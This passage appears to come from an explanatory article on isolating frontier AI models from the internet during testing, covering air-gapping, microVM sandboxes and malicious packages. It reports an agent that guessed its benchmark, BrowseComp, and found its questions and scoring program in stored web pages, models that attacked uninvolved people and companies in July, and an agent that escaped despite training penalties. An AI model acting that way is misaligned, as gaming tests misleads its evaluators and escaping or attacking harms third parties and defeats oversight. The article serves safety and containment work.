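Offline copies can also expose test material to the agent. The same agent guessed that its task came from a public benchmark, BrowseComp, and found the benchmark's questions and scoring program in the stored web pages. The engineer preparing a snapshot therefore has to check for test answers as well as malware.

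Isolation prevents researchers from measuring how a model treats the real internet. The July incidents provided evidence of this behavior, but only because the models attacked people and companies that had never agreed to take part. An operator can't justify repeating such attacks to get a more realistic test.

### How far to isolate

Experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) think that testing the models with the strongest hacking abilities may require air-gapping, or complete physical separation. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that air-gapping whole data centres would be worthwhile, because companies would have to station research teams at sites around the world.

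Both views can be right, because a company could air-gap a small group of machines for hacking tests and use network rules for its other work. The 200-package test isn't air-gapped, since the host still connects to the model and to the people running the test. But the model's code can't use those connections unless it first breaks out of the microVM.

### Better-behaved models

Most of these precautions would rarely matter if models reliably stayed within their limits. Anthropic's newer models do so more reliably than Mythos 5 did, but they still fall well short. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave properly when other safeguards fail, but it also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents.

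Training a model to behave takes time, and the company has to run the model's code throughout. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. In September, the training process already penalised the behaviour that led to the escape, but the agent did it anyway. The company also has to test a model to find out whether it is trustworthy, and should treat it as untrusted until it has the results.

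A model can install a hijacked package without doing anything wrong. If one had installed LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March in a sandbox with cloud keys and an internet connection, malware in the package could have stolen the keys.
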